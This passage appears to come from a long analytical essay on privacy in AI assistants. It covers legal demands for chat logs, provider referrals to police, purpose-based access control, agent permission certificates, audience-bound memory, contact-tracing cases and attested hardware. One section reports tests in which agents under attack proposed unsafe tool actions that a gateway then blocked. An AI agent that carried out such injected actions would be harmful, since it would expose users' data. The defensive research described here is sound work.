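The newspapers then sought a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang rejected this and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI said it would remove names, passwords and other identifying details before handing over the conversations, and says it has since complied (OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*). In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against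 reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

The newspapers have a reason to distrust OpenAI's privacy arguments. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for misleading the court about what OpenAI could search, and alleged that the company had deleted billions of relevant chats or made them unsearchable (CADE Project, *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*). OpenAI replied that the Times was invading the privacy of people with no connection to the case. Both complaints could be fair, since deleting a chat protects the user but can also destroy evidence against the company. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

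### When the provider calls the police

A provider can also go to the police without a request. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. In the six months before that quarter, it received 146 government requests for content.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides when to report users to police. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

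OpenAI's decision not to refer a ChatGPT user to the police illustrates the case for referrals. In June 2025 its systems flagged the user, and staff banned the account but decided that the evidence of planned violence fell short of the threshold for telling the police. The user later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman apologised to the community for not alerting the police. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have given police a chance to investigate.

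OpenAI also referred a ChatGPT user in Florida, Darren Zhou, to the FBI after he repeatedly described plans to hurt a former girlfriend. Local police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

In a less clear case, police in Brazil arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI supplied only his prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether his prompts read differently in context.

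Anthropic may have made similar referrals. According to a Florida arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Claude's safety systems flagged a woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office, human reviewers then examined them, and police became involved. Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

Critics object that this turns a conversation service into a monitoring system. To find 200 dangerous people, OpenAI has to run its detection software on the conversations of a vast number of harmless people, some of whom are writing fiction or venting anger. In a related dispute, two users sued in September, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies' staff review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People who fear that their chats will be read may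 also stop talking about violent thoughts, including to a chatbot that might have steered them towards help.

Scanning chats for threats is a surveillance use by the definition used here, even when it is justified. Most people would probably accept breaking a confidence to tell police about a credible threat to someone's life. But the list of reasons for a referral could grow. OpenAI has already loosened its criteria once, for an understandable reason, and the same software could look for other crimes. OpenAI also decides alone when to make a referral, without the judge's approval that a warrant requires.

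OpenAI has not said how many of the 200 referrals led to charges, how many concerned people who posed no danger, or how many conversations its staff read to find them. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures. With them, the public could weigh the lives protected against the innocent people whom police visited or detained.

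### What employers can see

Employers don't need a court order to get records from a system they administer. If Ruth searched her mail for the clinic's letter through a workplace version of ChatGPT that shows administrators its activity records, her employer might learn about the search without opening her mailbox. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools as one way other people can get access to chats. Product terms establish that some employers have this access, but not how many use it.

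Governments can also obtain data through work accounts. Anthropic encourages agencies to seek data directly from the customer where possible, and for a company account the customer is normally the employer. An employee might then depend on the employer, rather than Anthropic, to challenge the demand or tell her about it. The order to preserve deleted chats, however, did not cover Enterprise accounts. Moving a conversation from a personal account to a work account can therefore keep it out of such an order while exposing it to government demands made to the employer.

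## Enforcing purposes with permissions and data labels

An ordinary permission controls who can open a record but not what they use it for. For example, the scope that lets the assistant look for a grocery delivery through Ruth's mailbox connector also lets it look for signs of illness. Purpose-based access control releases data only when the declared purpose of a request matches the purposes allowed for that data.

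### Matching a request to the data

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) outlines an early system of this kind from IBM, named after the oath in which doctors promise to keep patients' secrets. In its example, an online bookshop records the purposes each customer has agreed to, and every query is tagged with a purpose. Bob lets the shop use his past orders for recommendations and Alice does not, so a query tagged "recommendations" returns Bob's books but not Alice's. A separate table lists which staff and programs may use each field for each purpose. For instance, customer service cannot see card numbers, even when the purpose is handling a purchase.

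Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, gave the idea a formal rule. They arrange purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and may also have a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below it and everything above it. If $A^*$ and $P^*$ are the allowed and prohibited sets after this expansion, the system releases the data for a declared purpose $a$ only if

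$$a \in A^* \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin P^*$$

Suppose the tree for Ruth's assistant has a branch called "assistance", which covers meal planning and scheduling, and another called "marketing", which covers third-party advertising. Her diabetes note allows assistance but prohibits scheduling.

| Declared purpose | In the allowed set? | In the prohibited set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planning | Yes | No | Released |
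| Scheduling | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Assistance | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Third-party advertising | No | No | Refused |

The system refuses "assistance" because a request that broad would include scheduling. Nobody can get around a prohibition by describing the purpose more generally.

Byun and colleagues store each purpose as one bit in a string, so a computer can test the rule with two simple operations. The database's owner can attach purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry, so two customers can set different rules for their phone numbers.

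However, the rule covers only access to stored data. Byun and colleagues explicitly leave out information flow, or what happens to data after someone reads it. An agent constantly copies and rewrites what it reads, so it also needs a rule for those copies and rewritten versions.

### When an agent combines two facts

Suppose the diabetes note allows only meal planning, and a calendar entry showing that Ruth works late on Tuesdays allows only scheduling. The agent summarises them as "Has diabetes and gets home late on Tuesdays, so needs a quick low-sugar dinner." A cautious system lets derived data keep only the purposes that all its sources share:

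$$\{\text{meal planning}\} \cap \{\text{scheduling}\} = \varnothing$$

The summary has no allowed purpose, so the agent cannot use it for anything. Byun and colleagues assume that nobody should collect data without an allowed purpose, so under their definitions the summary should not exist. But Ruth wanted this kind of inference when she asked for help with dinners.

| Treatment of the two facts | What the summary may serve | Result for Ruth |
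|---|---|---|
| Keep only the shared purposes | Nothing | The agent cannot use the summary |
| Allow any purpose of either source | Meal planning and scheduling | Her diabetes can reach her work calendar |
| Store the facts separately, with no summary | Not applicable | The meal planner does not know about Tuesdays |
| Label the calendar entry for meal planning too | Meal planning | She gets quick dinners, and scheduling cannot use the summary |

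The last treatment works best here and matches Ruth's reason for connecting her calendar. But whoever labels the entry has to foresee the combination. If they label the whole calendar for meal planning to be safe, the meal planner can also read about her other appointments.

The problem gets worse as the agent combines more sources. If each note independently has an 80% chance of allowing meal planning, a summary of ten notes has only an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$). Engineers call this build-up of restrictions label creep, and *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists it among the main challenges of running such a system at Meta. A memory that synthesises months of conversations, as ChatGPT's now does, could soon consist mostly of summaries that no task may use.

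A strict system therefore needs someone who can relax a label. If the agent shortened the summary to "needs a quick dinner on Tuesdays", the summary would arguably no longer contain health information, and scheduling could safely use it. Ruth is the obvious person to decide, but she would soon tire of approving every summary, and she cannot decide for her sister. The provider's staff could write general rules, although the company may profit from lenient ones. If the model decides, the system again relies on the model's trained judgement, and the labels were meant to reduce that reliance.

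### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta uses purpose labels on a very large scale in a system called Policy Zones. Meta (2024) explains the idea with an imaginary rule that its staff may use banana data for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. Engineers label the banana data, and Policy Zones checks each program that tries to read the data or pass it on.

Meta (2025) gives a more realistic example involving data about messages, such as delivery times, but not their content. Suppose an engineer writes a query that counts how many messages each user sends per day. Software first identifies the tables the query reads and the table it writes to. A checking service then tests whether the data's label allows the query's purpose and whether the output table carries the same label. For some uses, it also tests whether the query respects users' consent. If the query passes, the service issues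 a signed token, which a second service verifies before opening the data; otherwise, the query fails.

The system also labels machine learning models based on the data they are trained on. For example, it gives a spam filter trained on messaging data the messaging label, although engineers can override the labels it infers.

Meta calls relaxing a label "reclassification", and each label has its own rules for it. Human experts may review the case, or engineers may first transform the data, for example by adding enough statistical noise that the result reveals little about any one person. Meta also restricts who can create a label, attach it to a dataset or remove it.

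Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and performs trillions of consent checks an hour. These figures measure how much the system checks, not how many improper uses it has blocked or missed. Even so, they are strong evidence that a large company can track purposes through its own systems.

Meta's system took years to build, and putting a single requirement into effect can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. A new label starts in a logging mode, which records violations without blocking them, so that engineers can first fix the programs that enforcement would break. Meta initially let teams write intricate rules, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked a query. It switched to simple labels that, unlike Byun and colleagues' tree, have no hierarchy.

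*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) describes three other early approaches that Meta had to redesign, including using a single policy for every privacy requirement and running all the checks at a single point. Meta still cannot follow data precisely through some general-purpose code, so it keeps that processing separate.

Meta (2025) describes extending this infrastructure to generative AI, with its AI glasses as the main example. InfoQ (2026) reports that the controls can log a violation, block it or send the data along an approved route instead.

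### Permissions that last for one request

Policy Zones labels data, but a system can also limit what an agent may do for each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns a user's message into a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records it covers and the certificate's expiry time. It can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, and text in an email or attachment cannot widen its scope.

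If Ruth asks where her groceries are, a good certificate would let the assistant read recent messages from the supermarket and do nothing else. The gateway would enforce this by hiding the tool for sending email and rejecting a search for "biopsy". Unlike a connector scope, the certificate reflects what she is trying to do.

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway with certificates they had written themselves. Without certificates, the gateway exposed an unjustified high-risk tool or accepted an inconsistent action in all 74 attack or ambiguous tasks, compared with none when it had them. This shows that the gateway can enforce a correct certificate, but not that a model can write one.

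Three open-weight models then wrote the certificates and planned the actions. In 198 attack or ambiguous trials, the gateway accepted 40 drafts of improper actions but carried out none of them. The certificates only partly explain this result, since the gateway already turned risky actions into drafts for review. In the earlier test, it had carried out no unsafe actions even without certificates.

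None of the 108 trials of ordinary, legitimate tasks finished without review, and only 36 produced a draft that a person could approve. Most of the others failed because the model produced a malformed instruction. According to a reanalysis of the same trials, a stricter check would have stopped all 40 improper drafts but cut the number of useful drafts from 36 to 15.

The models had the most trouble writing precise limits. In a separate test, they identified the type of action, such as reading or deleting, in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records involved in only 18% to 58%. Identifying the records matters more for purpose limitation, because permission to read limits little if it covers Ruth's whole mailbox. These were fairly small open models, so the best current ones may do much better.

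The gateway also checks outgoing data, because an agent can misuse a suitable tool by putting the wrong information into it. In another test, which gave each model 54 attack tasks, models that could see every tool proposed unsafe actions in 50% to 93% of the tasks. Hiding the unnecessary tools reduced this only to between 44% and 70%. When the gateway also compared each action's contents with the certificate, it accepted none of the unsafe actions.

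A memory can last for years after the certificate for a request has expired. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that a system should mark sensitive data when an agent first reads it, keep the mark across sessions, and block any tool call that would send the data to an unauthorised destination. A mark put on the diabetes note in January could then stop the assistant from sending that information to Ruth's manager in March. If the system also marked everything the model wrote after reading the note, it could catch indirect references that a word filter would miss, such as a mention of her insulin.

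Qu and colleagues compared existing defences against four requirements, including control of data flows, and found none that met them all. One system, CaMeL, fully enforced the data-flow requirement, but it assumed that the agent's tools were trustworthy.

### Memories that keep their audience

An audience is easier to label than a purpose, because the system can often see who was present. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, attaches to each memory the set of people who were in the conversation when the agent recorded it. The system then gives the model a memory only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that set. If $V$ is the set of current viewers and $\text{Aud}(m)$ is the memory's audience, the condition is

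$$V \subseteq \text{Aud}(m)$$

If Ruth told the assistant about her diabetes in private, the note's audience is Ruth alone. The system never gives the model that note in her team's chat, so the model cannot repeat it there. If the system cannot identify who is present, it uses only public memories.

A second paper by Liu, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), extends the rule to summaries. When the agent combines sources that it cannot keep apart, only people in every source's audience can see the summary. This resembles the purpose rule that made Ruth's dinner summary useless, but here the result is never empty, because the owner belongs to every audience. Ruth could still see a summary of her private note and a message from her team. Only an explicit decision about a particular memory can widen its audience, and later summaries do not inherit the wider audience.

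In 10,000 synthetic histories, the two versions of the system assembled 200,000 model inputs, and none contained a forbidden memory. Ordinary retrieval put forbidden memories into 82% of its inputs. The system's design guarantees that forbidden memories are excluded, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

The rule did not stop the system from retrieving memories it was allowed to use. On average, its top five results included 97% of the relevant memories that the people present could see, compared with 67% for ordinary retrieval, which filled some of the five places with facts about other people. The effect on the model's answers is less clear. With ordinary retrieval, the model confused one person's facts with another's in only seven of 9,984 answers. It made no such mistakes with the new system, but the error was too rare for the planned statistical test to confirm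 an improvement.

The rule limits who can see a memory but not what the assistant uses it for. When Ruth is alone with the assistant, it can use every memory, whether she is planning dinner or drafting a message to her manager. The diabetes note can end up in that message unless the system counts the manager as a viewer of the draft. The rule also depends on matching every email address and account to the right person. If a match is wrong, the system will apply the rule for the wrong audience.

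### Whether users understand the rules they set

If Ruth is going to label her own memories, she needs to know what each label does. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, found that a preview with one use that the label allows and one that it blocks usually leaves the label's meaning ambiguous.

Tonni and Shahid give the example of a person who buys a desk for a temporary workspace. The person can choose whether the assistant may mention the purchase when asked, and whether it may use the purchase to guide recommendations for any task, only for that workspace, or not at all. This gives six possible rules. Suppose the preview shows that the assistant may suggest a matching shelf but may not infer a general taste for pale wood. Both statements hold whether the rule covers every task or only the workspace, so the buyer still does not know whether the desk will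 affect suggestions for a new home.

Tonni and Shahid counted 39 possible previews for the rule limited to the workspace. In 36 of them, the blocked example was something that none of the six rules would allow, so it didn't help the user tell which rule they had chosen. No preview was enough to identify the rule exactly. Two yes-or-no answers have only four possible combinations, too few to distinguish six rules, but three well-chosen examples are enough.

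In a small pilot, 20 people chose a rule, saw an uninformative preview, and predicted what the rule would do in two new cases. Ten made a mistake or were unsure at least once. Some expected the rule to allow a use that it blocked, and others expected the opposite. None of these ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers, half finished within 41 seconds, and nobody saw a better preview for comparison. The pilot shows that people can misunderstand even a simple memory rule, but not how common this is or whether a better preview would help.

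The study also tested whether software can tell that a new request belongs to an earlier task. A similarity score based on embeddings, the measure behind many memory searches, accepted 23 of 24 pairs of requests as the same task, although only 12 were. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, recognised 11 of the 12 and wrongly accepted none. The examples were fictional and AI helped label them, so real conversations may be harder. Still, the result suggests that a good model could help decide which purpose a request serves, and that embedding similarity could not.

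### Vague and false purposes

Byun and colleagues' rule offers no protection if the label is too broad. If a provider labels Ruth's diabetes note with the most general purpose in the tree and prohibits nothing, every declared purpose passes. A label such as "improving your experience" would have much the same effect. The tree prevents a vague request from getting around a specific prohibition, but only if the provider included that prohibition in the label.

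A declared purpose can also be false. In the 2002 bookshop example, an employee named Mallory wants to steal customers' email addresses. Customer service needs those addresses to answer questions about orders, so Mallory's query passes if Mallory gives its purpose as "purchase". Agrawal and colleagues proposed software that compares each query with past ones and flags unusual behaviour, such as reading thousands of records in a day. That might catch a bulk theft, but probably not an employee who looks up one former partner. Flock's search filters have the same weakness because they rely on the reason an officer types in.

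Byun and colleagues had people declare their own purposes and acknowledged that this "requires complete trust on the users". They suggested giving each program a fixed purpose instead, but noted that this fails for complex programs that use data in several ways. A general assistant is such a program. The system could also infer the purpose from someone's job and the software they are using. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) develops this approach by checking the purpose against attributes of the user and the situation.

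Certificates rely on better evidence because they take the purpose from Ruth's own message. That helps with the agent's actions but not with queries from the provider's advertising team, which don't begin with a message from her. The company itself would have to vouch for the purpose of those queries.

### Models that mix labelled inputs

Policy Zones can analyze a database query to identify its input and output tables. A language model's outputs are much harder to connect to its inputs, because the model processes all the retrieved notes together and any of them may influence any word of the answer. For example, a week of low-sugar menus might reveal diabetes even if the model never mentions it.

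The safe assumption is that an answer inherits the restrictions on everything the model read. Meta similarly labels a whole trained model instead of tracing the influence of each record. But for a personal assistant, this brings back label creep, since one irrelevant note in the input could restrict the entire answer.

A better approach is to filter by purpose before the model reads anything. If the system loads only notes that allow meal planning, the agent can always use the resulting summary for meal planning. In the earlier example, the system would leave out the calendar entry, so the agent would plan the menu without accounting for Ruth's late Tuesdays. That is a loss, but a smaller one than producing a summary that the agent can't use for any purpose.

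Filtering works only if the system identifies the purpose before the model starts. It also works less well when a conversation changes subject. Ruth might plan her dinners and then, in the same chat, ask the assistant to write to her manager. The diabetes note would still be in the model's input. The assistant could start each task with a fresh input, but Ruth would then have to repeat anything she wanted it to carry over.

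### Who controls the policy

All these systems enforce whatever policy the provider has set. Meta lists the allowed purposes for each label in a central configuration, so it could open all the data under a label to a new use by editing only that list. In 2025 Meta decided to use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads. If those conversations carry a purpose label, Policy Zones could enforce the new policy as reliably as the old one.

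The Hippocratic design makes such a change somewhat easier to notice. It stores the purposes each customer agreed to in their record and logs the agreement, so to add advertising, a company would have to alter the records of everyone who had not agreed to it. The company could still do this, because it controls the database. The agent designs have the same limit. Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude dishonest operators from the threats they consider, and Liu's guarantee holds only if the software that stores and checks the audiences is correct.

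Purpose labels still make function creep, in Koops's sense, harder. An engineer cannot quietly reuse labelled data for a new purpose, because somebody first has to change a rule, and the company can record who changed it and when. Whether the public learns of the change depends on who can read that record. Agrawal and colleagues suggested giving people a log of every query that used their data, though they worried that this would slow the database. With such a log, Ruth could see that an advertising system had read her diabetes note, even if the company had authorised it. Few people would check their logs regularly, but it might take only one person to notice the new use and complain.

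## Storing less, or storing what the provider cannot read

Permissions and purpose labels govern data that the provider can read, so the provider can allow a new use by changing a rule. Changing a rule would not let the provider use data it never kept or cannot read. A company could still decide to collect more in future, but it could not search Ruth's old conversations for signs of illness.

Covid-19 contact-tracing apps tested this difference in practice. Each was meant only to find people who had been near someone infected, but police wanted data from some of them. The data police could get depended heavily on the app's design.

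### What three contact-tracing designs made possible

Singapore's TraceTogether, which ran on phones and small wearable tokens, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. The encrypted record stayed on the user's device, which deleted it after 25 days. But a government server issued the temporary identifiers that the devices broadcast, and Smart Nation, the government's digital programme, said that authorised officials could decrypt the data. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, warned that anyone with access to such a server's keys, including law enforcement, could link the temporary identifiers to permanent ones.

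According to an opposition MP's speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), ministers had assured the public since at least mid-2020 that only contact tracers would use TraceTogether data. On 4 January 2021, a junior minister told parliament that police could obtain it for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, the minister in charge of the programme explained that police could order a person to hand over their phone or token, and admitted that he "had not thought of" the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his earlier assurances (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). By then, 78% of residents were taking part in the programme.

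In February 2021 Singapore's parliament limited police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, explains that the limit overrode any other law. Australia's list of agencies allowed to demand phone records had lacked such a clause. Officials who misused the Singapore data faced up to two years in prison. By 1 February 2024 the government had deleted all the data except that from one murder case in May 2020. Police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

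Apple and Google announced a different design on 10 April 2020. According to their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), each phone broadcasts random identifiers that change every 10 to 20 minutes and stores those it receives. Someone who tests positive can agree to publish the keys used to generate their phone's identifiers. Every other phone downloads the published keys at least once a day and checks for matches itself. The health authority gets the keys of infected people who consented and, when a phone finds a match, the day, length and signal strength of the contact. The authority never gets a list of who met whom, so police could not obtain one from it.

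Troncoso and colleagues, who proposed a similar system, were open about what it gave up. It could not locate places where infections clustered, and they decided against collecting extra data for epidemiologists. Singapore's more central approach gave human tracers names to call, and the government credited TraceTogether and other digital tools with cutting the average tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. (A central server does not have to make tracking possible. Hoepman (2021), in *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus*, proposed two centralised protocols that prevent anyone from tracing a device's location over time.)

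Germany's Luca app relied more on encryption. Visitors to a restaurant checked in by scanning a code, and Luca's server stored the record under two layers of encryption. The restaurant held the key to the outer layer and the health departments the key to the inner one. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state data protection regulator, accepted that the operator could not read the contact details. But Stadler, Lueks and colleagues (2021) warned in *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System* that an operator who misbehaved or came under pressure could get around the encryption, partly because the health departments and venues loaded their software from the operator's own server.

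In the misuse of Luca that came to light, police obtained data through a health department, so nobody had to break the encryption. On 29 November 2021 a man was fatally injured as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and police wanted witnesses. At their request, the health department reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant, according to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022), and police received the details of 21 guests. Luca's developer said it routinely refused police requests, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), but the health department was entitled to ask for data. The encryption protected the data from the operator but did not stop the people who held the keys from using them for another purpose.

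Since November 2020, German law had banned any use of the contact data except contact tracing, and the authorities involved admitted breaking the ban, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). Two months later, the chief prosecutor's office in Koblenz concluded that the access had been lawful. It also approved police use of paper contact lists in three other cases, weighing the seriousness of each crime against the guests' privacy, and objected only in a case about a sexual insult to a waitress. The state's justice minister reported this to parliament in a letter from the Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022). He added that there was little reason to fear further misuse, because restaurants no longer had to collect the data and the state had cancelled its Luca contract. An apparently absolute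 ban had become a case-by-case judgement, and the end of data collection settled the matter.

### The options for an agent

An agent's provider can limit what it stores or can read in several ways, and can combine them.

| Option | What it prevents | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory by default | Later reuse of notes nobody asked for | Saved chats and connected services |
| Expiry dates | Reuse of old data | Recent data, and copies made before the date |
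| Deletion that reaches copies | Recovery from summaries, indexes and backups | Copies in other services, and facts the agent can look up again |
| Memory on the device | Searches by the provider, and legal orders to it | The device itself, and whatever it sends with a request |
| A store the user holds | Access to the whole store by any one service | Whatever each service keeps after it gets an answer |
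| Attested processing | Reading by the provider's staff during a request | Flawed hardware, changed software and connected services |

Having no memory by default is the easiest option to understand, but it achieves little if the provider still saves the chats. A later model could use them to write the notes that the earlier model did not. Without memory, Ruth also has to mention her diabetes every time she wants a menu, and if she forgets once, she may get one that is bad for her.

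### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how far back anyone can look. With TraceTogether's 25-day limit, a seized phone could reveal only the last 25 days of contacts. An assistant could drop Ruth's delivery slot after a day and her Tuesday working hours when her timetable changes. Her diabetes is permanent, so any expiry date on that note would be arbitrary, and she would have to renew it.

Expiry also protects less than it seems to if investigators mostly want recent data, as they did with phone records. A court can suspend expiry, as when a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Deleting the original on schedule does not delete a copy already taken for another purpose, such as the contact data in the Singapore murder case.

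### Deletion that reaches summaries and backups

Deleting a memory is harder than deleting a file because the agent may have rewritten it several times. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where a deleted item can survive, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records. It can also survive in the plan an agent is following. If the provider restores a backup, the item returns unless the system reapplies every deletion made since that backup was made.

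Ruth could ask her assistant whether she has diabetes and take "I don't know" as proof that it has forgotten. But ordinary retrieval may miss a surviving summary that a different question would find. Lin and colleagues propose a stricter standard. Testers choose a set of probing questions and a small limit ε in advance, and the deletion of a fact *X* passes only if

$$\Pr[\text{a probe reveals } X] \le \varepsilon$$

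The testers also have to confirm that the probes could retrieve the fact before the deletion, since an agent that never stored it would pass too. A perfect pass covers only the stores and questions tested. It would not stop the assistant from opening the clinic's letter in Ruth's mailbox the next day and saving the fact again, so she would also have to deal with the letter or the connector.

One way to make the copies unreadable is to encrypt each memory and destroy its key when the user deletes the memory. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that does this for every memory derived from the deleted text. Whenever the model writes a summary, LinEra records everything in the model's context at the time as a source. Deleting a source makes every summary that depends on it unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the whole store and its current keys.

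In a test on ten long conversations, researchers deleted 1% of the individual messages. The measured drawback depended on how much text went into each summary.

| What each summary covered | Derived memories lost | Question-answering score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

If each turn has a 1% chance of deletion, a summary of four turns has a 3.9% chance of being lost ($1-0.99^4$), very close to the measured figure. A loss of 73% would require about 130 turns per summary. The scores were measured before the system rewrote the lost summaries from the remaining text, which would presumably recover some of the difference but take more computing.

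The test was small and used a small model, but short summaries did better in it both before and after the deletion. Providers have been moving the other way. OpenAI's memory now draws on many conversations at once, so deleting one remark this thoroughly could require OpenAI to rebuild much of its memory of a user.

### Memory on the device and in user-held stores

If Ruth's phone holds the assistant's memory and the provider has no key to it, the provider cannot search all its users for people with diabetes, or hand over her note if ordered to. Police can still search her phone, as they could in Singapore. The provider usually writes the app, so a later update could upload the memory. Ruth might be able to refuse that update, or might hear about it from someone who had examined the software.

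The harder problem is that phones run smaller models. Most memory systems send their contents to a provider's model for summarising and searching, according to *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, held with Mozilla, Amazon's cloud business and the Gates Foundation. The report suggests letting a local model handle sensitive operations and call on a larger one only with the user's explicit permission.

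Lin and colleagues describe another compromise, MemPrivacy, in which the device replaces sensitive passages with typed placeholders before sending them and restores the originals in the reply. This should work well for a name or an address, because a model can write a letter using placeholders. It would work badly for Ruth's menus, because the placeholder "health condition" doesn't indicate that the menus should limit sugar, and sending "diabetes" instead would reveal the information the placeholder was meant to hide.

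A user-held store keeps memory separate from any one assistant. In the Stanford workshop's design, each assistant requests the data it needs from the store, a control layer checks the user's permissions and returns the minimum, and a log records who received what. Earlier stores of this kind, often called pods, spread slowly because people had to host them themselves, few services supported them, and users could not set limits in ordinary language. Language models make the last problem easier to fix. According to the workshop report, the companies best placed to build rich memories also gain the most from preventing users from moving them elsewhere.

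The store controls each disclosure but not what the recipient does with the information afterwards. If Ruth's store discloses to a meal planner that she has diabetes, the planner's provider can save that fact under its own policy. After a year of planning her dinners, the provider could have assembled much of the information the store was meant to keep from it.

### Processing in attested hardware

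Attested hardware is meant to close that gap by letting a large model in a data centre use the data without the operator being able to read or keep it. A prominent example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to fulfil the request. If Ruth's phone sends such a server her diabetes note and asks for five dinners, the server must use the note only to suggest those dinners.

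The process starts with a private key that never leaves the server's security chip. Anyone can use the matching public key to encrypt a message that only that server can open.

Before using the public key, Ruth's phone asks for an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software the server is running. The statement identifies the software by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The phone sends the request only if the hash appears in a public log of the versions Apple has released. Cloud Security Alliance's *Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute PCC Initial Threat Modeling* describes this principle as releasing keys only to verified code.

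The server then decrypts the note, runs the model and encrypts the menu for Ruth's phone. An administrator can normally log in to a server and inspect it, but Apple left out the tools for doing so. The company says the servers have no remote shell (a way to type commands from elsewhere) and no interactive debugging (quoted in Gruber, 2024). In *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, Mortensen (2025) also lists anonymous authorisation as an essential part of the design. It lets a server confirm that a request comes from a legitimate user without identifying them.

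The server must discard the request after replying, and Apple's rules forbid keeping it even in logs or for debugging. The server also encrypts its storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart, so anything left behind becomes unreadable. Because the server keeps no data about Ruth, her phone has to store the diabetes note and send it again next week. Attested processing therefore works well with memory stored on the device.

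Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp in April 2025. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, and an ordinary AI summary feature would undo this by sending the text to Meta's servers. Private Processing sends it to attested servers instead. It covers particular WhatsApp features, so it does not prevent Meta from using people's ordinary conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads.

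### Who vouches for the hardware and the software

Users can trust an attestation only as far as they trust whoever signs it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praises much of Apple's design but concludes that attestation gives users limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the signing keys. A company willing or forced to deceive its users could in principle attest to an untrustworthy server. The design does make it hard to route a particular person's request to a particular server, so an attacker who controlled one server would get an arbitrary selection of requests and might never see that person's.

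Apple has since extended the system to servers in Google's cloud. There, the software attestation for any component that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. This answers part of the objection from Trail of Bits, because two companies would have to fail or collude. The shared software that runs the model also restarts often, which limits how long an intruder could stay in it.

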